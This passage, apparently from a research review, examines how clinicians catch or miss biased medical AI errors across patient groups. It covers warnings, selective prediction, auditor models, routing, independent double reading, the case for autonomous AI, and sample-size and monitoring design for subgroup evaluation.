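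People who had used the AI also applied its bias to new cases, tending to classify pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of its errors. The difference from people who hadn't yet used it was small in one experiment and moderate in the other (standardised differences of 0.37 and 0.61). Starting without the AI didn't protect people from its errors. People who did so got 7% of the critical pictures wrong at first and 37% once the AI began to advise them, even though about four in five participants in that experiment noticed that it made mistakes.

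This suggests that staff could keep making some of a biased tool's errors after a hospital withdraws it. Warnings may reduce this risk. In the second of the 2026 experiments, warned participants made about half as many of these errors as unwarned participants once the AI was off. In the third, warned participants did not differ significantly from either people who had never used the AI or people who had used it without a warning. Participants took only about 14 minutes to complete the task, so the experiments can't show whether such habits last for weeks.

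### Naming the weak group

A leaflet would be more specific than these warnings because it would name the group. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested something close to this with 225 online workers, who spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Each worker judged 30 items. Some worked alone, and some had an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate. The AI was right on 95% of 20 items, but on only 40% and 20% of the other two groups of five.

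A third set of workers had the same AI and also saw a message whenever an item belonged to one of the weak groups. For example, workers would read that the model was 20% accurate for this type of item. The researchers had already measured the accuracy gap and identified which items it affected, so the workers only had to know how to use that information.

Workers who saw the messages were more accurate overall than those without AI in two of the three tasks. But the messages clearly helped people correct the AI in only one of the six weak groups, two similar kinds of woodpecker. Workers without AI could tell these birds apart fairly well. Those with the AI alone did significantly worse, and those who also saw the messages did better than that. So the messages seem to have kept the AI from misleading people about a distinction they could already make.

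With the hotel reviews, the messages made no significant difference in either weak group. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that workers knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to override it. Yet there were only two possible answers, so anyone who always chose the opposite of the AI's in the weaker group would have been right 80% of the time. If people don't use such an extreme figure, a doctor may well struggle with a model that is right for 80% of patients in one group and 90% in another.

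The gains in the review task came from the items on which the AI was reliable. Cabrera and colleagues think that people who knew where the AI was weak relied on it more for ordinary items, but they found no significant difference on those items between workers who saw the messages and workers who had only the AI. If clinicians reacted the same way, disclosure could improve decisions for most patients but not for the group it was meant to protect, which would widen the gap between them.

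### What is known about clinicians

There seems to be no published trial in which researchers told practising clinicians how accurate a model was for particular patient groups and then measured whether the clinicians corrected more of its errors in those groups. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. The studies mostly examined the clinicians' expertise, their attitudes to AI, the explanations they saw and whether the AI's advice was correct.

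One study in that review found that sharing a model's performance figures made clinicians trust it more. That is reasonable if the model is good, but a leaflet reporting excellent overall results might also make doctors trust the model more for patients on whom it performs poorly. Two other studies found that explanations of a particular decision had more effect than general descriptions of a model, such as its overall performance. This suggests that a warning tied to one patient's result may have more effect than a leaflet.

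Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested general warnings to specialists in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*. They had 92 radiologists rate 15 mammography cases with AI suggestions, about a quarter of which were wrong. Some of the radiologists first watched a video in which experts described the pitfalls of medical AI. Others watched one about its strengths, one about both, or none. The radiologists tended to follow the suggestions whether they were right or wrong, and the videos had little effect. But the experiment split the radiologists among seven groups, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues showed that heatmaps don't protect clinicians from wrong suggestions either.

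### Weaknesses without a name

A leaflet can only list groups that someone has thought of and recorded. Bissoto and colleagues looked for other groups in a collection of 223,228 X-rays with unusually detailed patient information. They described each X-ray by their enlarged-heart model's prediction and by features from CLIP, a general-purpose image model. A computer then sorted similar images into 15 clusters, and they measured the model's performance in each.

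The model's sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded traits such as sex, age and race, but from 10% to 98% across the clusters. It detected 48% of enlarged hearts in men and 46% in women. Among patients with a body mass index above 40, it detected 47%, the same as for all patients. Yet in one cluster with an unusually large share of heavy men, it detected only about 10%. A doctor would not learn of this weakness from a leaflet that gave results by sex and body mass index.

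The full range exaggerates how much the recorded groups hide. The computer used the model's predictions to form the clusters, so it could group images for which the model nearly always predicted an enlarged heart. Such a cluster will necessarily have high sensitivity and low specificity, and the cluster with 98% sensitivity had a specificity of 2%. This objection applies less to the cluster of heavy men, where specificity was 95%, close to the average.

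Some of the clusters correspond to things a radiologist can see. One contained many patients with pacemakers, and others were mostly films taken from a particular angle. The model found 59% of enlarged hearts on films taken from back to front, but 46% on those taken from front to back, which make the heart look bigger. A warning about the angle could be more useful than one about age or sex, because the radiologist can recognise a front-to-back film and would know that the model tends to miss enlarged hearts on it.

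Other clusters have no such description. In one of them, the model found only 22% of enlarged hearts, but the researchers couldn't link the images strongly to any recorded characteristic. When they replaced CLIP with an image model trained on biomedical data, they got a partly different set of clusters, including one of older patients that hadn't appeared with CLIP. Developers therefore can't expect to list in a leaflet every group on which a model performs poorly.

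The clusters can still help improve the model. When Bissoto and colleagues retrained their model to do better on the cluster with many pacemakers, the average of its sensitivity and specificity on pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The comparison used only 200 labelled test images, so the improvement could be due to chance.

Bissoto and colleagues also suggest flagging patients in clusters where the model is weak for specialist review. Software can assign a new film to a cluster even if nobody knows what the images in that cluster have in common, so the clinician wouldn't have to remember a list of groups or work out whether the patient belongs to one. But the review would help only if the specialist judged those films better than the model does.

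## Can care be arranged so that less depends on vigilance?

Warnings rely on clinicians remembering where the model is weak, and flags that replace recommendations still leave clinicians to find the errors. Software that sends doubtful films to a specialist doesn't rely on anyone remembering the model's weaknesses. Researchers have also proposed changing which outputs a clinician sees, who decides each case, or the model itself.

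### Hiding answers that are probably wrong

Selective prediction means hiding a model's output when it is likely to be wrong, so that it can't mislead clinicians. The software scores each output's reliability, based for example on the model's confidence or its record with similar patients, and shows only the outputs that score above a threshold.

Estimates of the benefit of withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong usually assume that clinicians will then decide as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025). As in the team's earlier experiment with biased models, the clinicians judged whether hospital patients had pneumonia, heart failure or COPD. This time, the researchers did not deliberately introduce the model's errors. The model made 135 predictions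 about 45 patients, and the researchers picked out 28 that were nearly all wrong.

Each clinician diagnosed three patients without AI and six with it. About half the clinicians saw every prediction. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the 28 bad ones. The table shows how clinicians did on the diagnoses those 28 predictions were about.

| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions hidden |
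|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Disease diagnosed in patients without it | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Disease missed in patients with it | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the bad predictions brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to its starting point, and treatment accuracy about halfway back. But clinicians diagnosed disease less often than they would have without AI, whether or not patients had it. The rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% could be chance, but the number of needed treatments they failed to give also rose by 35%, a statistically significant increase. In signal detection terms, they were as good as before at telling ill patients from well ones (d′ was about 0.9 in both cases) but needed more evidence before making a diagnosis.

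Jabbour and colleagues had required these clinicians to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the disease was present. Some may still have taken a deferral as a hint that the disease was absent. The diseases with a score on the screen may also have come to mind more easily.

The last two rows of the table matter most for performance gaps. Hiding the model's answer halved the false diagnoses when the model had wrongly predicted a disease, but didn't help when it had wrongly ruled one out. So selective prediction might well protect patients over 80 from a model that predicts pneumonia in all of them, but do little for the women, young adults and Black patients whose disease CheXzero tended to miss. This is an inference, because the study didn't report results by patient group.

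The researchers also already knew the right answers when they chose which predictions to hide. A real system has to guess which ones to hide, and some models provide little information to guide that guess. The general-purpose model that Kale and Bajwa tested assigned such high confidence to its wrong answers about collapsed lungs that a confidence threshold would have hidden very few of them.

### A second model that checks the first

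In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, called an auditor, to identify which of the main model's predictions were likely to be poor. They used records of emergency patients from hospitals in Nashville and Boston. The main model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care within a day, and at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days.

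To train the auditor, the researchers ran the main model on the patients it had learned from and marked the predictions that were wrong or very uncertain. The auditor learned to recognise such cases, and the software then hid the main model's predictions for similar new patients. The researchers built three versions, one of which used the main model's predicted probability, its uncertainty and the clinician's own assessment.

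Brown and colleagues simulated how clinicians would respond to the model, using clinicians' original decisions from the records and a set of rules. The simulated clinicians changed a decision only if the model predicted a worse outcome than they had. In those cases, they always changed it for patients who were elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or arrived with a severe complaint, and changed it 20% of the time for everyone else. The table gives the AUC for each arrangement, with the range across the three auditors in the last column.

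| | Model alone | Clinicians alone | Every prediction shown | Auditor hides some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

The auditors prevented most or all of the damage the model would have done at discharge, where the clinicians were better than the model. At triage, where the model was better, they lost at least half of the improvement it would have brought. An auditor therefore mainly protects against a poor model, and gives up much of the benefit of a good one.

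The researchers measured unfairness by averaging two gaps between groups, one in the share of bad outcomes predicted and one in the share of false alarms, then added up the results for race, age and sex. Decisions made with the auditor were often fairer than those made when clinicians saw every prediction. They were at least as fair as decisions by clinicians alone where the model was more accurate than the clinicians, but no fairer where the clinicians were more accurate. The total score can improve even when the gap for one trait, such as race, gets worse.

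The simulation probably overstates how much the auditors help. It assumed that clinicians would return to their original decision whenever an auditor hid a prediction, but that assumption failed when Jabbour's team tested it on real clinicians. The rules also made the simulated clinicians follow the model's warnings for every elderly patient but only some younger ones, so part of the result for age comes from the rules.

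### When software falls silent more often for one group

Brown and colleagues worry that, in their method, an auditor might learn that the main model does badly in one group and hide most of its predictions for those patients, so that only other patients get the model's help. This didn't happen in the simulation, but they didn't test a systematically biased model. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models tend to be less certain about groups that are rare in their training data, so it could easily happen elsewhere.

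Whether hiding a model's predictions improves accuracy depends on how many of them are wrong, and the study by Jabbour and colleagues allows a rough estimate. Hiding the bad predictions raised diagnostic accuracy by 8 points, from 56% to 64%. Showing the other 107, which were 91% accurate, raised it by 5 points, from 80% without AI to 85%. If those figures held elsewhere, hiding predictions would improve accuracy only when at least about 38% of them were bad. If a model were wrong about 20% of a group and the software hid every prediction for that group, clinicians would gain 8 points on a fifth of the patients and lose 5 on the rest, so their overall accuracy would fall by 2.4 points.

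So the software has to pick out individual errors, because hiding every answer for a group the model serves poorly is too crude. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* found that withholding uncertain answers can still work well if the model is already equally accurate across groups, but that is little help to a hospital whose model is less accurate for some of them. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of abuse, since an institution could cite uncertainty as an excuse to defer decisions about people it would rather not serve.

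### Dividing the patients between model and clinician

Routing systems give each case to either the model or the clinician, so nobody has to check the model's cases. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School proposes such a system for radiology. The AI would read the films it is confident about and clinicians would read the rest, seeing its advice only when they were unsure. He bases the proposal on a randomised study of 227 radiologists in which the AI had a higher AUC than 78% of them. Its help didn't improve their average accuracy because they gave its advice too little weight.

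*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which combined 420 papers on people working with generative AI, also found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only an association. *MPD²-Router* (2026) reports that CoDoC, a system that chooses between an AI's reading and the usual clinical process, can improve accuracy and reduce workload in screening. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, a strategy in which physicians assisted the AI was more accurate than the physician alone for eight of nine physicians, significantly so for three. But that study combined readings that the AI and the physicians had made separately, and Jabbour and colleagues point out that such calculations can't show how a physician would behave on learning that the AI had passed a case on.

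Rajpurkar's plan would be dangerous for a patient group if the model were confidently wrong about it, because no clinician would read the films that the model handles alone. Ordinary review catches some of these errors, though fewer than people hope.

The cases that the model passes to a person will also be an unusual mixture. *Too Much of the Same* tested three routing methods on chest X-rays from a collection in which only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods passed 10% of all films to a person, those films included between 38% and 48% of the ones with a collapsed lung. A hospital may want this, since a person then reads more of the films on which a mistake would be dangerous. But the model still reads the remaining films with a collapsed lung, and it was trained on few examples of them.

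Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, designed a routing system that takes account of performance gaps between patient groups. It has a separate classifier for each group and a gate that uses the image to set how much weight each classifier and the clinician receive. The system doesn't need to know which group a new patient belongs to, so it can be used when those records are missing or unreliable. On several collections of medical images, it balanced accuracy, fairness and clinicians' workload better than methods that address only fairness or only human–AI cooperation. But developers need group labels to train it, so they can't design it around weaknesses that nobody has identified, such as the cluster of heavy men whose enlarged hearts Bissoto's model missed.

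### Deciding first, and separately

In a simpler design, clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's. The evidence that this helps them reject errors is mixed. The intensive care physicians who decided first stopped most of the dangerous doses, but in the heart-sound experiment, people who answered first did no better when the AI failed. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' review of 52 studies, which found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed the case to the other. This supports keeping the clinician's own assessment, but it doesn't show that recording it first helps.

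Recording the clinician's answer first also allows a check that depends less on anyone's resolve. If the clinician and the model each answer without seeing the other's answer, software can compare the two and send every disagreement to a third reader, even when nobody suspects an error. Clinicians and the model will usually disagree more often about patients in groups where the model errs more, so those patients get more attention even if the hospital has never measured the difference in error rates.

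How well this works depends on whether the clinician and the model make the same mistakes. In group B of the earlier worked example, the model is wrong about 200 of 1,000 patients, and clinicians working without it would be wrong about 150. Suppose there are only two possible answers and a third reader settles 90% of disagreements correctly, which is optimistic for hard cases.

| | Disagreements | Both wrong, so nobody checks | Final errors |
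|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated | 290 | 30 | 59 |
| 100 errors shared | 150 | 100 | 115 |

Ordinary review, with clinicians correcting half of the model's errors and changing 2% of its right answers to wrong ones, left 116 errors in this group. So comparing independent answers could halve the errors or barely reduce them. It also requires a third opinion for between 15% and 29% of patients, and an honest first answer from the doctor. A doctor who is short of time may type in a quick guess and wait for the model, and their disagreements will then be of little use for judging either of them.

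### Repairing the model or switching it off

None of these arrangements makes the model more accurate. If a developer cut the model's error rate in group B of the worked example from 20% to 10%, the final error rate there under ordinary review would fall from 11.6% to 6.8%, the same as in group A.

Zhang and colleagues group the available fixes by when developers apply them. Before training, developers can rebalance the data so that rare groups count for more. After training, they can adjust the outputs, for example by setting a different threshold for each group, though this only reduces missed cases by adding false alarms, or the reverse.

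Zhang and colleagues consider changes to the training process itself the most effective, but these have drawbacks too. Adversarial training penalises a model for holding information that could reveal a patient's sex or race, and often makes the model less accurate. GroupDRO trains the model to do as well as possible in whichever group it currently serves worst, but can lower its overall performance. Someone then has to decide how much accuracy to give up for most patients to narrow the gap between groups. The gain can also be small, as it was when Bissoto's team retrained their model for patients with pacemakers.

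If a repair fails, a hospital can stop using the model for that group. No published study seems to have measured how this affects patients. The right comparison is between clinicians alone and clinicians with the model, in that group. In group B, clinicians alone misjudge 15% of patients, but with ordinary review of the model's output they misjudge 11.6%, so switching the model off would do harm even though the model is weak there. If clinicians corrected only 20% of the model's errors in B, they would misjudge 17.6% of patients, and switching it off would help.

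A restriction also has to be workable. An age limit is easy to apply, but a limit by skin tone is not, because records seldom include skin tone. A hospital that withheld a useful tool from patients because of their race might also be discriminating against them.

### The case for removing the clinician

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from clinicians' poor record at review. In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that once AI is better than doctors at a task, "having humans in the loop will likely worsen patient care" (quoted in Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). They expect AI to be ready to work alone on some, and perhaps many, medical tasks by 2030.

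Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) supports its claim that AI is better than physicians with a comparison on complex real cases. OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset. In a trial with diabetes patients, those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Most of the studies the essay cites predate models that reason step by step, so newer models would probably do better still.

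The evidence that clinicians then make things worse comes largely from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which analysed 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. Where the AI alone did better than people, adding people lowered performance by about half a standard deviation. The same researchers' 2026 analysis of generative AI again found that teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

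Emanuel gave Southwick the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, which means it makes 10 errors in 10,000 cases. If clinicians correct half of those errors, they still do net harm if they change more than 5 of the 9,990 right answers to wrong ones, or about one in 2,000. In several of the experiments on wrong advice, clinicians changed between 10% and 20% of right answers to wrong ones.

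The argument is serious, and the American Medical Association's reply doesn't really answer it. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" because health care is about people (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Axios, 2026). Robert Wachter, who co-wrote the commentary on the limits of vigilance, concedes that AI given a well-chosen set of facts will often beat doctors, who may get in its way. But he objects that the essay neglects what physicians contribute beyond diagnosis and choosing treatments (*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter, 2026).

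Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer in the same post with a study of 461 real online visits in which an AI questioned the patients. The physicians could see the AI's recommendations and still gave worse ones. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to be the same study. The study covered simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, and in 21% of cases the AI's confidence was too low for it to recommend anything. The critique adds that the researchers didn't discuss why, so it's impossible to say whether some kinds of patient went without a recommendation more often than others.

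Better recommendations may also not make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where a language model improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failures. Emanuel himself wants more studies in real care. Two of his co-authors have a financial interest in the results, since Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual clinic that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

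Even if all the essay's evidence is sound, it concerns averages. Suppose a model is wrong for 20% of patients in a group that makes up 5% of all patients, and for 2% of everyone else. Suppose also that clinicians correct half of the model's errors and change 4% of its right answers to wrong ones, which is better than most clinicians did in the experiments.

| Final errors | Most patients | Small group | Everyone |
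|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians review every case | 4.9% | 13.2% | 5.3% |
| Model decides alone | 2.0% | 20.0% | 2.9% |
| Clinicians review only the small group | 2.0% | 13.2% | 2.6% |

Removing clinician review nearly halves the overall error rate but makes the small group much worse off. If a study reported only the last column, the change would look like a success. Keeping review only where the model is weak gives the best result, but this requires someone to know where the model is weak.

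Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found in a 2024 analysis that where people were better than the AI, the two together beat either alone by nearly half a standard deviation. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues with online workers, the AI was right 73% of the time on both hotel reviews and birds. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues compared whole tasks, but the same may be true of patient groups within a task.

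Even the worse-served group doesn't always need the clinician. In the skin-disease experiment by Groh and colleagues, the ordinary model correctly diagnosed 58% of the dark-skin images of the eight main diseases. Primary-care physicians using it correctly diagnosed only 22% of all images of those diseases, and did worse on dark skin than on light. The test was hard on physicians, but the model alone would have correctly diagnosed more of the patients with dark skin in those photographs.

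## How should a model with a human reviewer be evaluated?

To choose between a clinician, a model and the two together, a hospital has to know how often each is wrong about the patients in question. In group B of the earlier worked example, the two together misjudge 11.6% of patients, compared with 15% for clinicians alone and 20% for the model alone. The hospital needs the rate for clinicians alone to tell whether the model helps these patients, and the rate for the model alone to tell whether review corrects anything. If it looked only at group B, it would also miss the 6.8% error rate in group A.

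Separate tests of the model and the clinician can't replace a test of the two together, as two studies of Google's mammography software show. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated using the software in place of the second human reader, and cancer detection rose by 17.7%. But the simulation left out arbitration, in which readers confer on whether to recall a woman for more tests. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), 22 readers carried out the arbitration for two London centres. The final detection rate was 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 with two human readers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

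The arbiters cancelled most of the AI's extra finds. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 34% of the cancers that otherwise came to light at the next screening round, three years later. Arbitration reduced this to 8%, not far above the 5.5% for two human readers. Based on the published rates, arbitration cancelled about 73% of the false alarms and about 25% of the correct recalls. The arbiters sometimes had good reason to doubt the AI. Experts had marked the position of 84 of the overruled cancers, and the AI had failed to locate 36 of them correctly.

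### Setting up the study

The participants should be the people who will use the model, because Groh and colleagues found that generalists and specialists gained differently from the same suggestions. They should also work with the threshold the hospital will use. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* tested three AI systems, all more accurate for women over 70 than for women aged 40 to 49. When the researchers set the thresholds using only the younger women, false alarms in a population of all ages more than doubled for one system and at least tripled for the other two.

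The true diagnosis has to come from a source other than the clinicians and the model. Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months so that cancers everyone had missed could be found. But the cancers found at the original screening were, by definition, in women the original readers had recalled, so human reading before arbitration scored 100% on those cancers. Past diagnoses are an especially poor standard for a condition that clinicians tend to miss in one group, such as autism in girls.

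Researchers also need to know what the clinicians would have decided without help. They can ask for an answer before revealing the model's, which shows directly how many right answers clinicians give up after seeing the model's. But answering first may change how clinicians treat the advice. If they will see the model's output straight away in routine use, it is better to randomise access and compare decisions made with and without it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues did this with a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised clinicians instead of patients, because clinicians who had used the tool in one consultation might apply what they had learned from it in the next.

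The software should also run in the background for patients whose clinicians don't use it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes such a setup in Germany, where the AI assessed all 461,818 women but radiologists got its support only if they opened a particular viewer. Researchers can use such records to find the patients the model is wrong about and compare how well clinicians judge them with and without its answer.

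The model's errors can be natural or seeded. Natural errors are realistic, but a good model makes so few that the study has to be very large. Seeded errors are quicker to collect, but researchers often use too many. For example, a third of the recommendations that Festor and colleagues showed to intensive care physicians were unsafe. A reasonable compromise is to collect errors that the model has made in each group and mix them into a list of past cases at the rate the model makes them. The list should include missed disease as well as false alarms, since clinicians seem to find missed disease harder to catch.

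Seeding errors in live care would endanger patients, but evaluators can safely study real errors by showing clinicians the model's output only after they have made their own decision. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scottish service where human readers finished their normal assessment of 10,889 women before anyone saw the AI's results. Readers then reviewed the 1,345 women whom only the AI had flagged for recall. They recalled 55 and found 11 more cancers. This design records readers' decisions with and without the AI for the same women, and the AI's result can't lead a reader to cancel a correct recall. The design can't be used to study how readers behave when the AI's result is on the screen from the start.

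### How many cases does it take?

For each group, the study should report the correction rate, the false override rate and the resulting final error rate. The correction rate usually determines how large the study must be, because it is measured only on cases where the model is wrong.

In the worked example, clinicians correct 50% of the model's errors in group A and would have to correct 74% in group B to close the gap. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If c₁ and c₂ are the two correction rates, the number of model errors they need in each group is about:

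n = 7.85 × [c₁(1 − c₁) + c₂(1 − c₂)] / (c₁ − c₂)²

The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. For proportions of 50% and 74%, n is about 61. The number of cases needed then depends on how often the model errs.

| Correction rates to tell apart | Model errors per group | Cases if 20% are wrong | Cases if 10% are wrong | Cases if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 74% | 61 | 305 | 610 | 3,050 |
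| 50% and 60% | 385 | 1,925 | 3,850 | 19,250 |

If the concern is missed disease, only patients with the disease count as cases. Suppose 1% of women have breast cancer and a model misses 20% of the cancers in one group. To collect 61 missed cancers, researchers need 305 cancers, which requires about 30,500 women from that group. If the group makes up 5% of everyone screened, they would have to screen 610,000 women, far more than took part in the German study. For small groups, a study will nearly always have to add extra cases.

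A finding of no difference between groups would mean that clinicians correct the same share of errors in both, which in the worked example leaves almost half of the gap in place. Researchers should therefore be careful about treating this result as reassuring, even though it would be in most subgroup analyses.

Measuring the false override rate also takes a large sample. If the rate rose from 2% to 5% in group B, clinicians would have to correct another 12 percentage points of the model's errors there to compensate. Detecting that difference requires about 590 correct outputs in each group, or roughly 730 cases in group B, more than twice the 305 in the table.

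All these numbers are correct only if every decision is independent, but a study usually collects many decisions from each clinician. A careful clinician will catch more errors than a hurried one, so ten decisions by one person provide less information than ten decisions by ten people. The usual correction is to multiply the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of model errors each clinician reviews and ρ measures how alike one clinician's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different clinicians) to 1 (identical). With ten errors per clinician and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so a study that would have needed 61 errors per group needs 116.

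The penalty is smaller if every clinician reviews patients from both groups, because a careful clinician then raises the correction rate in both. Some of it remains because clinicians also differ in which group's patients they judge better. Repeating the same cases causes a similar problem, as it did in the chest-pain trial, where all the physicians judged a single case.

Finally, researchers have to test whether the model's effect on decisions differs between groups. A significant effect in one group but not in the other doesn't show that the effects differ. In the German study, cancer detection was 22.6% higher with AI among women aged 60 to 69 (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 42.4% higher) and 12.1% higher among women aged 50 to 59 (3.6% lower to 30.5% higher). Only the first effect is significant, but a rough direct comparison of the two gives a p-value of about 0.4, which is little evidence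 that the effect differs by age.

Testing whether a model widens the gap between two groups takes a lot of data. Suppose about 80% of decisions are right and researchers want to detect a gap that widens by five points, as it did among the generalists in Groh's experiment. They would need about 2,000 decisions for each group with the model and 2,000 without it, or 8,000 in all. To detect an average benefit of five points, they would need only about 2,000 in total. A trial just large enough to show that a model works is therefore much too small to show whether it works equally well for both groups.

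### What the large field trials report

Mammography has the largest trials. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening in which AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination and also helped them detect cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both arms. The improvement was consistent across age groups and breast densities. In women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). These figures are about 9 and 14 points below the respective averages, although estimates for such a small group are bound to be imprecise.

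This is good news for those women, and it is evidence that AI made up for a weakness of radiologists. But the trial had no arm in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether radiologists made up for a weakness of the AI. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the researchers collected no data on race or ethnicity, so the trial can't show anything about those either.

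Eisemann and colleagues found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and the rate was higher with AI in every subgroup they examined by age, breast density and screening round. They also came close to making the missing comparison when they calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations the AI tagged as normal. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than with standard reading, instead of 17.6% higher, and radiologists would have recalled 15% fewer women. Radiologists using the AI found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal. The subgroup results cover only detection and recall, so they don't show whether most of those 20 women belonged to one small group. If they did, leaving these examinations unread would harm that group most.

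The same figures are weak evidence that the tag itself makes radiologists less alert. Radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 normal-tagged examinations when at least one of them used the AI viewer, and 2.3 per 10,000 when neither did. But the difference is statistically borderline (p ≈ 0.05), and the radiologists chose which examinations to open in which viewer. Some preferred to read the normal-tagged ones with AI and the rest without it, which forced the researchers to change their whole analysis. Randomizing access to the AI viewer would have prevented this problem.

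Warren and colleagues come closest to the right design, because they measured decisions before and after human review and gave results for 29 subgroups, some defined by ethnicity or deprivation. They saw no notable differences between AI-supported and human reading in any subgroup, but 25 of the 29 contained fewer than 300 women with cancer. About 9% of the women in the study were Black. If the same share holds for the 93 women whose cancers the AI flagged and the arbiters dismissed, about eight were Black, far too few to show whether arbiters overrule the AI more often for Black women.

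Results also tend to omit patients the software can't handle. Warren and colleagues excluded 8.7% of women for technical reasons, such as breast implants, and the AI in the Scottish study couldn't process about a tenth of the examinations. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* and similar studies may describe a tool as fair to every group while some women get no help from it. Hospitals should count these women in their group's final error rate.

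In primary care, the evidence comes mostly from Penda Health, a private network in Nairobi and a neighbouring county. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across 39,849 visits when clinicians had help from a language model. In the randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it, and the adjusted difference could be due to chance. The researchers found no sign that the effect varied by age, but treatment failed for only 196 of the 9,347 patients analysed, and only 136 patients were over 55. At the average rate, about three of these older patients would have had a treatment failure, so the trial could have missed even a very large effect on them.

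### Monitoring after deployment

A study tests one version of a model in one period, so its results may not hold when conditions change. When researchers tested Google's mammography software at two London screening services, without affecting care, it initially flagged 11% to 12% of women for recall, compared with 4% to 5% for the first human reader. The researchers had set the recall threshold using images from 2016, but the test took place in 2023. They raised the threshold after about two weeks, but results varied so much from week to week that further drift was hard to detect. Recall rates also depend on equipment. In the 2016 images, the software flagged 10.9% of women screened on a newer machine and 6.3% of those screened on an older one from the same maker.

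The easiest form of monitoring is to log how often clinicians override the model for each patient group. This helps to spot sudden changes, but the override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right. The table shows two invented wards, each with 1,000 model outputs, of which 100 are wrong. It assumes only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong output always gives the right one.

| | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Override rate | Final errors |
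|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward 1 | 90 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 10% | 20 |
| Ward 2 | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% | 180 |

The logs would look identical even though one ward made nine times as many errors as the other. A higher override rate for one group is just as ambiguous. Clinicians may be catching the model's extra errors in that group, or they may distrust it there for no good reason.

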